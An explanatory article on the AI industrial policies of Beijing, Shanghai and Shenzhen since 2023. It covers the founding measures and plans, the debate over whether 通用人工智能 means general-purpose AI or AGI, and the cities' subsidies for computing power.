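# Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen government programs for general artificial intelligence

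## What did the three cities issue, and why in 2023?

Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are the main centres of China's artificial intelligence industry, and since 2023 their governments have run programs to help local firms and institutes build large models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data, such as those behind chatbots. Three documents established the programs: Beijing issued 21 measures in May 2023, Shenzhen published an action plan on 31 May, and five Shanghai agencies signed 11 measures in October. Between them, the cities offer developers cheaper computing power, training data, workspace, research money and help with registering their products. Beijing's government said it was supporting "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能, or general AI), a term that can mean either a general-purpose system or a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

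Officials may have used "general artificial intelligence" in the weaker sense, in which case the programs are industrial policy for a new kind of software. But if they meant the stronger sense, three of China's richest cities have been paying for an attempt at human-level AI, and the few lines on safety in their documents matter a great deal.

The scarcest resource the cities provide is computing power, or compute. To train a large model, developers run text or other data through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. A large model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, so training it takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Answering users' questions then takes more compute. Capacity is usually measured in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. *三地政策利好通用人工智能发展，赋能千行百业释放价值潜能*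 (Yan and Fu, 2023), a broker's note on the three cities' policies, cites estimates by the research firm IDC that China's compute for AI grew from 155.2 EFLOPS in 2021 to 268 in 2022. Such figures are comparable only at the same numerical precision, because a chip does more calculations per second when it stores each number with fewer digits.

### Why cities make AI policy

China's central leadership usually sets a broad direction and leaves the details to ministries and local governments. City governments have land, industrial budgets, state-owned investment funds and large stores of public data, as well as a say over power supply for data centres. They also compete for firms, which bring tax revenue and jobs. Beijing and Shanghai have the rank of provinces. Shenzhen is part of Guangdong province, but it is a special economic zone whose legislature has unusual freedom to write its own rules.

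These three cities matter more than most in AI. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, cites a May 2023 science ministry report that traced most of China's large language models to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, notes that Beijing is also home to many of the most advanced companies and institutes, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and that the city government works with national institutions to support them.

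The central government had also singled out these cities well before ChatGPT. The science ministry named its first national AI pilot zones in 2019, including all three cities, according to Deng in *Chinese tech hub Shenzhen pushes action plan to boost city's computing resources*. In a pilot zone, the central government invites local officials to try things out first. Shenzhen's government used its pilot-zone status to justify its 2023 plan.

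Local officials show their place in the chain by opening a document with a list of the higher-level documents it carries out. The chain extends below the city to districts and development zones. Published in June 2026, Bao'an District Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *深圳市宝安区促进人工智能服务器产业链高质量发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) sets out a Shenzhen district's plan for makers of AI servers. Its first lines cite an opinion of the State Council, China's cabinet, and a city plan on the same industry. The Qianhai Authority, which runs a development zone in Shenzhen, likewise cited the city's AI regulation and its 2023–2024 action plan as grounds for its own subsidies. These citations are partly ritual, but they show which document an official expects to be held accountable for.

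A known drawback of the arrangement is that everyone builds the same thing. Within days of the first city plans, Zhao Zhiyun, who headed a research institute under the science ministry, told the state-run *Economic Daily* that localities should play to their own strengths and avoid wasteful duplicate construction (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *人工智能产业布局提速*).

### Regulations, measures, plans and drafts

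These documents differ in who passes them and how they can be used, though English-language coverage often calls them all "regulations" or "policies".

A local regulation (条例) is a law that a city's legislature passes and that stays in force until the legislature changes it. The standing committee of Shenzhen's people's congress adopted one for AI, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2022), on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. Shanghai has a similar regulation, which its agencies cited a year later as a basis for their large-model measures.

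Measures (若干措施) come from the city government or its departments and need no vote in the legislature. They are a numbered list of things the administration undertakes to do, typically kinds of support, and they bind officials more than companies. Before a company can receive that support, a department has to write rules for applicants. Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026) sets the rules for grants under a set of AI measures from 2024. The bureau publishes a guide, firms apply, and officials check the papers. Expert review follows, then an audit, a site inspection and a public notice of the intended winners, all under a cap on total spending. When a Chinese policy document offers "up to" a certain sum, that sum is a maximum, and a firm may receive less.

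An action plan or implementation plan (行动方案, 实施方案) has a time limit, usually two or three years, and its main readers are other officials. It sets goals and tasks, and the better plans assign each task to a named office. In Beijing's later plan for applying AI, almost every paragraph ends by naming the responsible office, such as the education commission for AI in schools and the health commission for AI in hospitals. An office that misses its task has to explain why to its superiors, but citizens and firms can enforce little of the plan.

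A draft for comment (征求意见稿) has no legal force, but officials are sometimes more candid in a draft than in the final version. The draft of the Beijing Municipal Government's 2023–2025 plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, listed the city's weaknesses: too little original research, core technologies controlled by others, a shortage of top talent and scattered commercial use. A draft's terms can change, so anyone who quotes a subsidy or safety clause from one needs to check that it is in the final version.

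### What happened in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese officials reacted quickly. On 13 February 2023 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a white paper promising to help leading local firms build rivals to ChatGPT (Caixin, *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT*, 2023). Until then, the national leadership had spoken only in broad terms. At the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2022, the yearly meeting that sets economic priorities, it had called for faster development and wider use of frontier technologies such as AI.

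The more specific signal came on 28 April 2023 from the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. In one sentence of the published summary of their meeting, they called on officials to take the development of general AI seriously, create an environment where innovation could thrive, and take risk prevention seriously. Heide identifies this as the first Politburo summary to promote general AI. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan and the documents that followed it had rarely mentioned general systems.

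The Politburo had met to discuss the economy. The passage on technology from that meeting, which ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* gives in English, is about modernising industry, self-reliance in science and keeping China's lead in new energy vehicles. General AI therefore entered top-level policy as part of an economic agenda. Local officials could infer from this that the departments handling industry, science and investment should respond, but it does not show what Politburo members thought general AI might become.

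Beijing dated its measures twenty-five days after the Politburo meeting, but its officials had started work earlier. The white paper came out ten weeks before the Politburo met, and the city also published a draft policy before the final measures. Jiang, in *China's capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms*, reported that the draft already included state-funded compute and an admission that good Chinese-language training text was scarce. The Politburo's sentence most likely gave a name and political cover to work already under way, and Beijing then used the Politburo's term in the title of its measures.

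Two practical concerns made the work urgent. The first Chinese chatbots were not as good as the American ones. In June, Nanhai Today (2023), a local newspaper in Guangdong, carried a report that they fell short of OpenAI's GPT-4 in understanding of meaning, store of knowledge and completeness of answers. The chips needed to catch up had also become hard to buy, because the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. Heide notes that Beijing's officials called the need for compute "urgent" (紧迫) and planned to draw on data centres in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Shenzhen's government was responding to the same shortage.

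### The founding documents

Beijing was the first of the three cities to issue a program. It issued its *Several Measures to Promote the Innovation and Development of General AI* on 23 May 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that the city presented the measures to the public on 30 May, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a yearly technology conference. In the official English version from the Beijing Municipal Government, the 21 measures fall into five parts. Three measures concern compute, three concern data, and five concern research on models, including ways to test them and new routes to general AI such as agents and brain-inspired systems. Six cover uses of the technology in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving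 cars and city management. The last four cover supervision, including help with the national security assessment and ethics training for researchers.

At the same forum, the city announced a companion plan for 2023 to 2025, which the measures are meant to carry out. This plan, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), is broader and contains less about general AI. It sets 16 tasks, and its recurring theme is independence from foreign suppliers through domestic AI chips, domestic software frameworks for training models, and Chinese control of the whole industry. Officials wanted self-sufficiency in computing chips by 2025, according to Global Times' *China's first-tier cities issue coordinated plans targeting AI industry growth* (2023). Around the same time, the city launched a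 General AI Industry Innovation Partnership Plan, which pairs model developers with suppliers of compute and data and with organisations willing to try the results.

Beijing's 21 measures were final policy from May 2023. AGORA, a widely used database of AI laws and policies, wrongly lists them as proposed and not yet enacted in its entry *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023). In July 2024, three city agencies cited the measures and the companion plan as documents whose spirit they were carrying out, which officials do not do with a proposal.

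Shenzhen published its plan on 31 May 2023, the day after Beijing's announcement. Its title refers to speeding up the "high-quality development and high-level application" of AI in the city during 2023 and 2024, and does not include the term general AI. Jin counts six areas of work, including more compute, stronger core technology, a denser cluster of firms, and a better supply of data and talent. Shenzhen is a manufacturing city, and its government wanted smarter robots for industry and transport. On the same day, it released a first list of "City + AI" uses and announced a family of AI investment funds. Deng reports that it planned a digital platform to share out existing compute. It also promised to start the third phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain, a supercomputing facility for AI, before the end of the year.

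On 30 May 2023, Shanghai released a policy to encourage private investment in general. It extended an interest subsidy for AI projects to the end of 2027 and offered private firms vouchers for renting compute, but the city didn't issue a document about large models until five months later. Shanghai is the easiest of the three cities to misdate because news stories from the start of June describe AI policies from all three. Global Times called the policies "coordinated" because they appeared within 24 hours, but the timing is weak evidence of a joint plan, since Shanghai's policy was not specifically about AI. Three city governments under the same market pressure, a month after the same Politburo meeting, would also probably have produced something similar without talking to one another.

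Shanghai's counterpart to the other two documents is the *Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of Large AI Models (2023–2025)*, dated 20 October 2023 and made public in November. Five bodies issued it: the city's commissions for the economy, for development and for science, the finance bureau, and the internet office of the municipal Party committee. The issuers therefore include both funders and regulators of online content. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023) groups its 11 measures under four headings: the ability to innovate, the supply of compute, chips and data, practical use, and the business environment. Shanghai is a centre of chip-making, and one measure aims to get local AI chips tested and used at scale.

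Shanghai's text mentions general AI, though less prominently than Beijing's. In the covering notice, the five bodies listed an innovation ecosystem for general AI among their aims, closely echoing the Politburo's wording. The matching phrase in the preamble to the measures is an "open and safe" innovation ecosystem, with no mention of general AI. The term appears once more, in the first measure, where the city offers to support research on the basic theory of general AI. The measures are mostly about large models, as their title indicates.

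| | Beijing | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Measures, with a companion plan | Action plan | Measures |
| Date | 23 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 | 20 October 2023 |
| Issuer | City government | City government | Five city bodies |
| Size | 21 measures; 16 tasks in the companion plan | Six areas of work | 11 measures |
| Named in the title | General AI | AI | Large models |
| Emphasis | Research, compute and data | Industrial use and shared compute | Compute, local chips and practical use |

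A fourth document, issued by the government of Guangdong province on 13 November 2023, is often confused with Shenzhen's. It sets out 22 "implementation opinions" on building a leading centre for the *general AI industry*, which InvestHK's *Guangdong issued "22 Implementation Opinions" on development of the General Artificial Intelligence* summarises in English. Its title names general AI and Shenzhen lies within the province, so the phrase is easily misattributed to the city. Shenzhen's own 2024 plan also happens to have 22 measures, which adds to the confusion. The provincial policy covers facilities far from Shenzhen, such as the data centres at Shaoguan, and a plan for freer movement of data between Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao.

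### The documents that followed

All three founding programs had end dates, and the cities have kept replacing and adding to them. The table lists the main successors.

| Date | City | Document | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Beijing | AI computing infrastructure plan, 2024–2027 | Large clusters in place of scattered data centres |
| July 2024 | Beijing | "AI+" action plan, 2024–2025 | Large models in industry and public services |
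| July 2024 | Shenzhen | AI action plan | 22 measures, from compute to smart driving |
| 2024 | Shenzhen | Measures for an "AI pioneer city" | Grants to firms |
| December 2024 | Shanghai | "Moulding Shanghai" (模塑申城) implementation plan | AI across the city's industries |
| March 2025 | Shenzhen | "AI pioneer city" action plan, 2025–2026 | Robots, chips and large models |
| April 2025 | Beijing | Action plan for software firms | Services that help other firms use AI |
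| July 2025 | Shanghai | Measures to expand the use of AI | Subsidies for wider use |
| January 2026 | Beijing | AI innovation action plan | Nine lines of work over about two years |
| March 2026 | Shenzhen | AI server industry plan, 2026–2028 | Manufacture of AI hardware |
| 2026 | Beijing | Measures on AI agents | Chips and software for agents |

From 2024 the emphasis shifted from building models to using them. In Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), the commission and its partner agencies still wanted three to five strong home-grown base models, but they also wanted 100 good industry models and 1,000 success stories from business. The city's 2025 plan for software firms continues this shift, with up to 30 million yuan for eligible enterprises, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils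 Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy* (2025). Compute remained a concern. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions* reports that the capital's AI data centres were fragmented and that officials wanted to merge their efforts into big clusters.

Shenzhen tied its plans to manufacturing. Its 2024 plan includes wearable and household devices and connected cars, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ unveils action plan to boost AI development* (2024), and cross-border data flows, according to Luo and Chen's *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer* (2024). In March 2025 the city released a plan for AI devices alongside its general one (EyeShenzhen, *City reveals strategies to propel AI sector*, 2025). A year later it set out to become a centre for designing and making servers for AI data centres (Deep News, *Shenzhen's Strategic Move in AI Computing*).

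Beijing's plan of January 2026 makes basic research a priority again. Wang (2026), in the newspaper *China City News*, lists the plan's nine areas of work, including original theory, domestic compute, AI for science, robotics, open-source software and safety governance. The city wants a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips within about two years. Later in 2026, its development commission and other departments issued measures that appear to concern AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The departments promise processors for system calls and complex task scheduling, which make sense only for agents, although a machine translation on the trading platform Webull has "smart devices" in the title.

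These later texts still use the phrase "general AI", and Shenzhen, which left it out of the title of its first document, now uses it too. According to the trade site Laoyaoba, the city's industry bureau said a purpose of its March 2025 plan was to seize the strategic opportunity of general AI development. The tasks under that heading include robot hands, assisted driving and small models that run on a phone or other device.

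## What do the cities mean by "general artificial intelligence"?

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能. Its last four characters are the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, and the first two, 通用 (*tongyong*), mean "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can therefore render the term as "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). "General-purpose AI" fits any software that can handle many kinds of task, as the chatbots of 2023 already could, but AGI in English usually means human-level AI.

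Chinese readers face the same ambiguity. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on the term's first character, Yan Hongxiu distinguishes "general" meaning not confined to one field from "general" meaning resembling human intelligence.

The choice of English word can make a modest promise sound far more ambitious. In its first measure, Beijing promises to find compute for what the city's English version calls "the AGI sector". If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI" instead, the same sentence reads as an offer to help local firms train chatbots. The word "sector" favours this modest reading, because in May 2023 Beijing had many companies building large models but none with human-level AI to sell.

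### "AGI" in Beijing's English version

The Beijing Municipal Government uses "AGI" throughout its English text, including in places where the strong sense of the term hardly fits. Under measure 12, officials want "AGI technologies" to answer residents' questions about policy, respond to their requests and simplify applications. Under measure 13, they want the same technologies to guide patients through medical services and help with diagnosis. The financial uses in measure 15 are risk control, investment advice and customer support.

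Chatbots and simpler programs were already doing versions of these jobs, such as staffing a help desk, so the cities don't need a machine with human-level intelligence for them. The meaning is clearest in Measure 17, which uses "AGI technologies" and "large models" for the same thing. It opens with the use of AGI technologies in running the city, then sets the task of applying large models to the "urban brain", a system that pools city data to help officials make decisions.

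"General-purpose AI" would be the better English translation in these passages. The city's translators may have chosen the best-known equivalent of the Chinese term without meaning to announce anything.

### How officials and the state press explained the term

The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 did not define general AI, and state newspapers soon offered explanations. *Economic Daily*, which communicates the Party's economic policy, described it as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, according to a footnote by Heide. Universality fits either translation of the term. Autonomy is more demanding, since chatbots at that time mostly just responded to questions. But the definition doesn't use human ability as a standard, so a system could have all four properties to some degree and still be far less capable than a competent adult.

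In a commentary on 26 June 2023, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, predicted that general AI would drive a new wave of technological revolution and industrial change, as The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reports. Its examples were office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting. The dangers it listed were threats to intellectual property, personal privacy and the fight against online fraud, all of them problems with software that people could already buy. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, also treated general AI as already under way when he spoke that month of the opportunities and challenges its development was bringing, in a speech translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023).

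The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gave a more useful account, because it had to tell applicants what to build. In August 2023 it invited firms and institutes to compete in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) lists the tasks for each in an annex. For general AI, officials asked for training chips, clusters of at least 1,024 processors, collections of training data and software to manage AI risks. They also asked for large models for language, speech, vision and mixed media, and for applications in factories, public services and science.

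The ministry's targets for 2025 required entrants to train a vision model with more than 100 billion parameters and a language model that performed very well on over 30 benchmarks with few or no worked examples. Officials said the language model should match the leading foreign products. They were asking Chinese firms to catch up with companies such as OpenAI, and they used "general AI" simply as the name for this category of product.

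Other official outlets have used the term in the stronger sense. ChinaTalk found a 2019 opinion piece in the newspaper of China's top prosecutors about who is criminally responsible for the acts of "AGI robots". The editors of *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, introduced an article on future war by explaining that AGI represents a higher level of intelligence than AI. The article, by Rong and Hu, appears in English as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, and its original Chinese headline includes the letters "AGI".

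Chinese also has a less ambiguous term, 强人工智能, or "strong AI". *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a future technology whose dangers might include an uncontrollable consciousness of its own, and gives "AGI" as the English equivalent. Beijing's officials could have ruled out the modest reading by putting "strong AI" in the title of their measures. They used the Politburo's term instead, but that was the politically obvious choice, so it is weak evidence of what they meant.

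### The dispute over translation

Specialists, including some at the same institution, disagree about which English term should be the default. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates Chinese documents for American policymakers. In a note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the translator prefers "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, and because the translator thinks "AGI" wrongly implies a resemblance to human cognition.

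That note accompanies an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and argues that China should pursue several routes to general AI, including modelling human cognition. The interview is an awkward example for the note's argument because "AGI" fits Zhu's use of the term, even if it doesn't fit how most Chinese writers use it.

The translator refers readers to *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) for a fuller discussion. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who are also at CSET, have since rejected the distinction. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who spent years in China, popularised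 "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang conclude that both countries have the same goal.

Their evidence shows that "AGI" is a normal translation, but not what writers mean by it. Beijing's English version is an example of the interchangeable use that Hannas and Chang describe, and it applies "AGI" to customer support at a bank. A Chinese author can put "AGI" in brackets and still be thinking of a chatbot. The term's origin doesn't settle the question either, because officials who picked it up in 2023 may not have known or cared what Wang meant by it.

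The CSET translator's "usually" describes a tendency across many writers, so it doesn't settle what the term means in a particular passage. Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, finds that Chinese technical writing has no consistent definition of the term or measure of progress towards it, and that promotional writing oversells the technology. City policies borrow from both kinds of writing. No single translation will be right for a whole document, so it is better to interpret the term in each passage by what officials were offering to pay for.

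### Beijing's measure 11

By that test, measure 11 is the part of Beijing's program where "AGI" is most plausible. It follows four measures on large models, which cover algorithms, tools for handling training data, testing, and supporting software and hardware. In measure 11, the city commits to developing the basic theory of general AI and exploring "new paths" to it (探索通用人工智能新路径). It names three paths: general intelligent agents, which pursue goals by themselves in varied settings; embodied intelligence, which perceives and acts through a physical body, usually a robot; and brain-inspired intelligence, which borrows its designs from the workings of neurons.

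The same part of the document covers both large models and new paths to general AI, so the term probably isn't just another name for large models. It seems to refer to a goal that large models might not reach, or might not reach alone.

The list also matches the ideas of Chinese scientists who openly aim at human-level AI, whose views Qian collects in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AGI to come through three stages of interaction, first between language models and people, then between agents and virtual worlds, and then between embodied AI and the physical world. He thinks a machine becomes truly intelligent only when it can perceive its surroundings, act on them and learn from the result. Zhu regards natural abilities such as language and emotion as the real embodiment of human intelligence, and his institute builds agents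 that learn by interacting with people.

In 2024 Zhu's institute released "Tong Tong" (通通), a simulated little girl whose name repeats the first character of 通用. The institute's brochure calls her the world's first general intelligent agent and says the city government included her in its work report that year. City leaders were pleased enough with this research to boast about it, but that doesn't mean they were forecasting human-level machines.

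Some analysts read much more into the document. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025), Johnson calls Beijing's measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable objective. Of the 21 measures, only measure 11 fits that description well. Johnson counts the uses in medicine, finance and city government as part of the AGI agenda, but they are the best evidence that officials were using the term loosely.

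Johnson also traces the ambition back to the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, which includes the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). Yet Johnson writes in the same article that national policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Qian thinks readers could safely take the 2017 phrase to mean general-purpose AI. The phrase is too short to be strong evidence on its own. "Data-driven" describes a method, and nothing in the phrase makes human ability the standard.

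### Shanghai's theory clause and its 2025 calls for projects

The only comparable passage in Shanghai's 2023 measures is an offer to support research on the basic theory of general AI. The measures use "large models" for the products the city wanted companies to build and "general AI" for a scientific problem. The support for basic theory may also mean the city believed that present methods leave something out. But the clause is short, and the measures don't define the term.

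On 17 April 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited applicants to take on "new-generation general AI" tasks. The call used a format called *jiebang guashuai* (揭榜挂帅), in which a government posts a list of problems and organisations volunteer to solve them. Johnson cites it as part of a comprehensive AGI agenda. The notice, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), lists five fields under the term.

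| Field | What the city asked for |
|---|---|
| Embodied intelligence | Robot hands, joints, batteries and chips; training data and test platforms |
| Scientific intelligence | Models for particular sciences; tools for drug design, new materials and extreme weather |
| Spatial intelligence | Perception and generation of 3D spaces for robots and virtual worlds |
| Swarm intelligence | Coordination of many agents, such as drones or factory devices |
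| Brain-inspired intelligence | Models that use less energy and forget less; brain-computer interface products |

Some of this research is ambitious. Today's AI models tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and solving this problem would matter to anyone trying to build AGI. But other items are hard to reconcile with the strong sense of the term. Robot batteries are a component, and the science heading includes "vertical" models, which developers build for one field rather than for general use. Officials here were using "general AI" as a broad label for whatever seemed likely to come after chatbots.

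The terms were also modest. Winners had two years to finish. The city offered introductions to customers and partners and help working with universities, but money only for especially good projects. The application form covers technical indicators, industrial value and expected results for 2027, but not progress towards human-level ability.

Part of Shanghai's notice appears to be a stock paragraph about AI with the word "general" added. The opening section of the State Council's 2017 plan says that AI has entered a new stage and lists five new features, including human-machine collaboration and open swarm intelligence. Shanghai's notice says that *general* AI has entered a new stage and also lists five new features, two of them identical to those in the 2017 plan and the other three updated. An official who adapted the text this way probably did not think of general AI as a separate and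 far more consequential technology.

Thirteen days later, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality issued its own call for basic research, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). Its title joins the two terms as "general AI large models" (通用人工智能大模型). The call has nine technical topics. Several concern abilities that a human-level system would need, with topics on robots that teach themselves new skills, models that keep improving in a changing environment, and agents that plan long tasks. Others are narrower, such as understanding long videos or detecting AI-generated content. The commission planned to fund up to two projects per topic at 500,000 yuan each, so the technical topics could cost at most 9 million yuan in the first round. That is enough to fund small research teams but not to train a leading model.

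### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

The strongest case for the AGI reading comes from China's national 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, which sets priorities up to 2030. One sentence of the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then calls for officials to 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". The next sentence is about developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific models.

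Qian argues that these sentences put AGI and general-purpose large models on different tracks. She writes that the modest reading was safe for the 2017 plan but no longer is. Her argument rests partly on the drafters' use of a separate expression for general-purpose models a few words later, which suggests that by "general AI" they probably meant something else. The verb "explore" also supports her reading, because China already had many general-purpose models in 2026 and it would be strange to "explore" the way to something it had.

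Qian's English, "pathways toward the development of" AGI, suggests that AGI is a destination. That reading fits better, because the technologies listed just before the clause are largely the ones that Chinese scientists had been proposing as routes to human-level AI. The Chinese wording leaves some room for doubt, however, because it has no word for "toward". Officials also write of exploring development paths for industries that already exist, so the clause could mean working out how general AI should develop. The next sentence contrasts general-purpose models with industry models and does not mention AGI.

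One online discussion of the sentence is titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but one participant replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the reference notable but deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" does not commit the government to a near date or a particular method. It adds that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English.

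Even if the 2026 plan separates the two ideas, the cities' earlier documents may not. The table shows how the main texts relate general AI to large models.

| Document | What comes under "general AI" | Relation to large models |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures, May 2023 | Large models and their uses; agents, embodied and brain-inspired AI | Included, with "new paths" beside them |
| MIIT call, August 2023 | Chips, data, four kinds of large model, applications | Included |
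| Shanghai measures, October 2023 | Basic theory; an innovation ecosystem | Mostly separate, but undefined |
| Shanghai industry call, April 2025 | Five fields from robots to brain-inspired AI | Includes models for single sciences |
| Shanghai research call, April 2025 | Basic research on "general AI large models" | Joined in one term |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Paths to explore | Separate sentence |

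Most of the 2023 evidence, especially MIIT's list, goes against this idea. MIIT's officials wanted general-purpose large models and specialised industry models to develop together, and they put this goal under the heading of general AI. The 2026 Five-Year Plan has much the same goal but puts it in a separate sentence, next to general AI. That change supports Qian's claim that something shifted at national level, but it is also a reason not to assume that city officials had already made the distinction in 2023.

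Beijing's document as a whole also fails the test. It puts large models and measure 11 under one heading about the orderly development of general AI, and measure 17 uses the two terms interchangeably. Measure 11 on its own comes closer to passing. Its "new paths" are close to the national wording of 2026, and two of them, agents and embodied AI, are on the later list. Shanghai's theory clause is compatible with the distinction but too brief to confirm it. In 2023, the cities used "general AI" mainly for large models and what companies could do with them, while a small part of their research programs was for something further off that they did not define.

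## How do the cities subsidise computing power?

Compute comes first in Beijing's 21 measures, and all three cities have committed large sums to it. They subsidise it in three ways. City governments pool chips already in local data centres, so that developers can find spare capacity in one place. They help companies build new computing centres that any customer can use. They also pay part of the bill when a firm or institute rents compute, usually with a voucher (算力券). A firm can benefit from all three by renting chips at a public centre through a city platform and having the government pay part of the cost.

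### Pooling existing chips

Pooling was the fastest response to the shortage, which US export controls had worsened, because it needed no new chips. Data centre owners connect to a city platform, whose software tracks which chips are idle and sends customers' jobs to them.

Beijing began by choosing suppliers of computing power. In May 2023, its economy and information technology bureau and two other agencies named 39 partners for their general AI partnership plan, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. Two of the 39 were compute partners. Heide identified them as Alibaba's cloud company and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, and expected teams building large models in the city to get priority access to their machines. Other companies could join by invitation or by applying. The cloud company's parent group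 was also listed as a developer of large models, so some of the start-ups the plan was meant to help would be renting computing power from a competitor.

The city's role was to reserve computing capacity and subsidise it. Nanhai Today reported that officials would reserve a block of capacity for teams training large models and start-ups adapting existing models to a particular industry, both of which needed it urgently. By July 2023 the bureau expected more than ten compute partners to offer cheap capacity to small and medium-sized firms. It also announced a first batch of subsidies worth over 40 million yuan for companies training large language models (China Daily's *Country to boost policies, develop national standards for LLM technology*, 2023).

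Shanghai subsidised both suppliers and users of the compute in its pool. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2023 measures, a company could earn a reward for installing AI compute in the city by the end of 2024, but only if it joined the city's scheduling platform and accepted jobs from it. Local developers could claim a subsidy for renting compute, but only from the pool, which brought customers to the suppliers that had joined.

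Deng reports that Shenzhen's officials expected their planned platform to solve the shortage. That was optimistic, because a platform can put idle chips to use but cannot easily combine scattered chips into one large machine. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually, and the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole job. Shanghai's measures call for links of at least 100 gigabits per second between computing centres, but a single AI server can exchange data with neighbouring servers faster than that. Chips of different makes also need different software. Pooling is therefore most useful for smaller jobs, such as adapting a finished model or answering users' questions.

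Officials seem to have recognised both problems. Beijing officials shifted their plans to large clusters in 2024. In its plan for 2025 to 2027, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization asked for scheduling software that could run clusters of 10,000 chips and manage several kinds of chip together. It also asked cloud companies to bring existing chips under common management, so the pooling work the city had begun in 2023 was still unfinished in March 2025.

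### Public computing centres

Building new centres takes longer but adds capacity. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) named two in its second measure, the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center. "Public" means open to customers in general. The city's 2023–2025 implementation plan calls such centres "commercial", and users pay rent unless a subsidy covers it.

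Construction of the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform began on 15 September 2023. It opened a 3,500-petaflop cluster in March 2024 and passed 10,000 petaflops a year later, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). That made it the largest single AI cluster in the city. The operators say that it can train models with a trillion parameters, and that over 99% of training jobs finish in a typical year because their software predicts and repairs hardware faults. Reliability matters because training runs can last for weeks and one failed chip can stop all the others.

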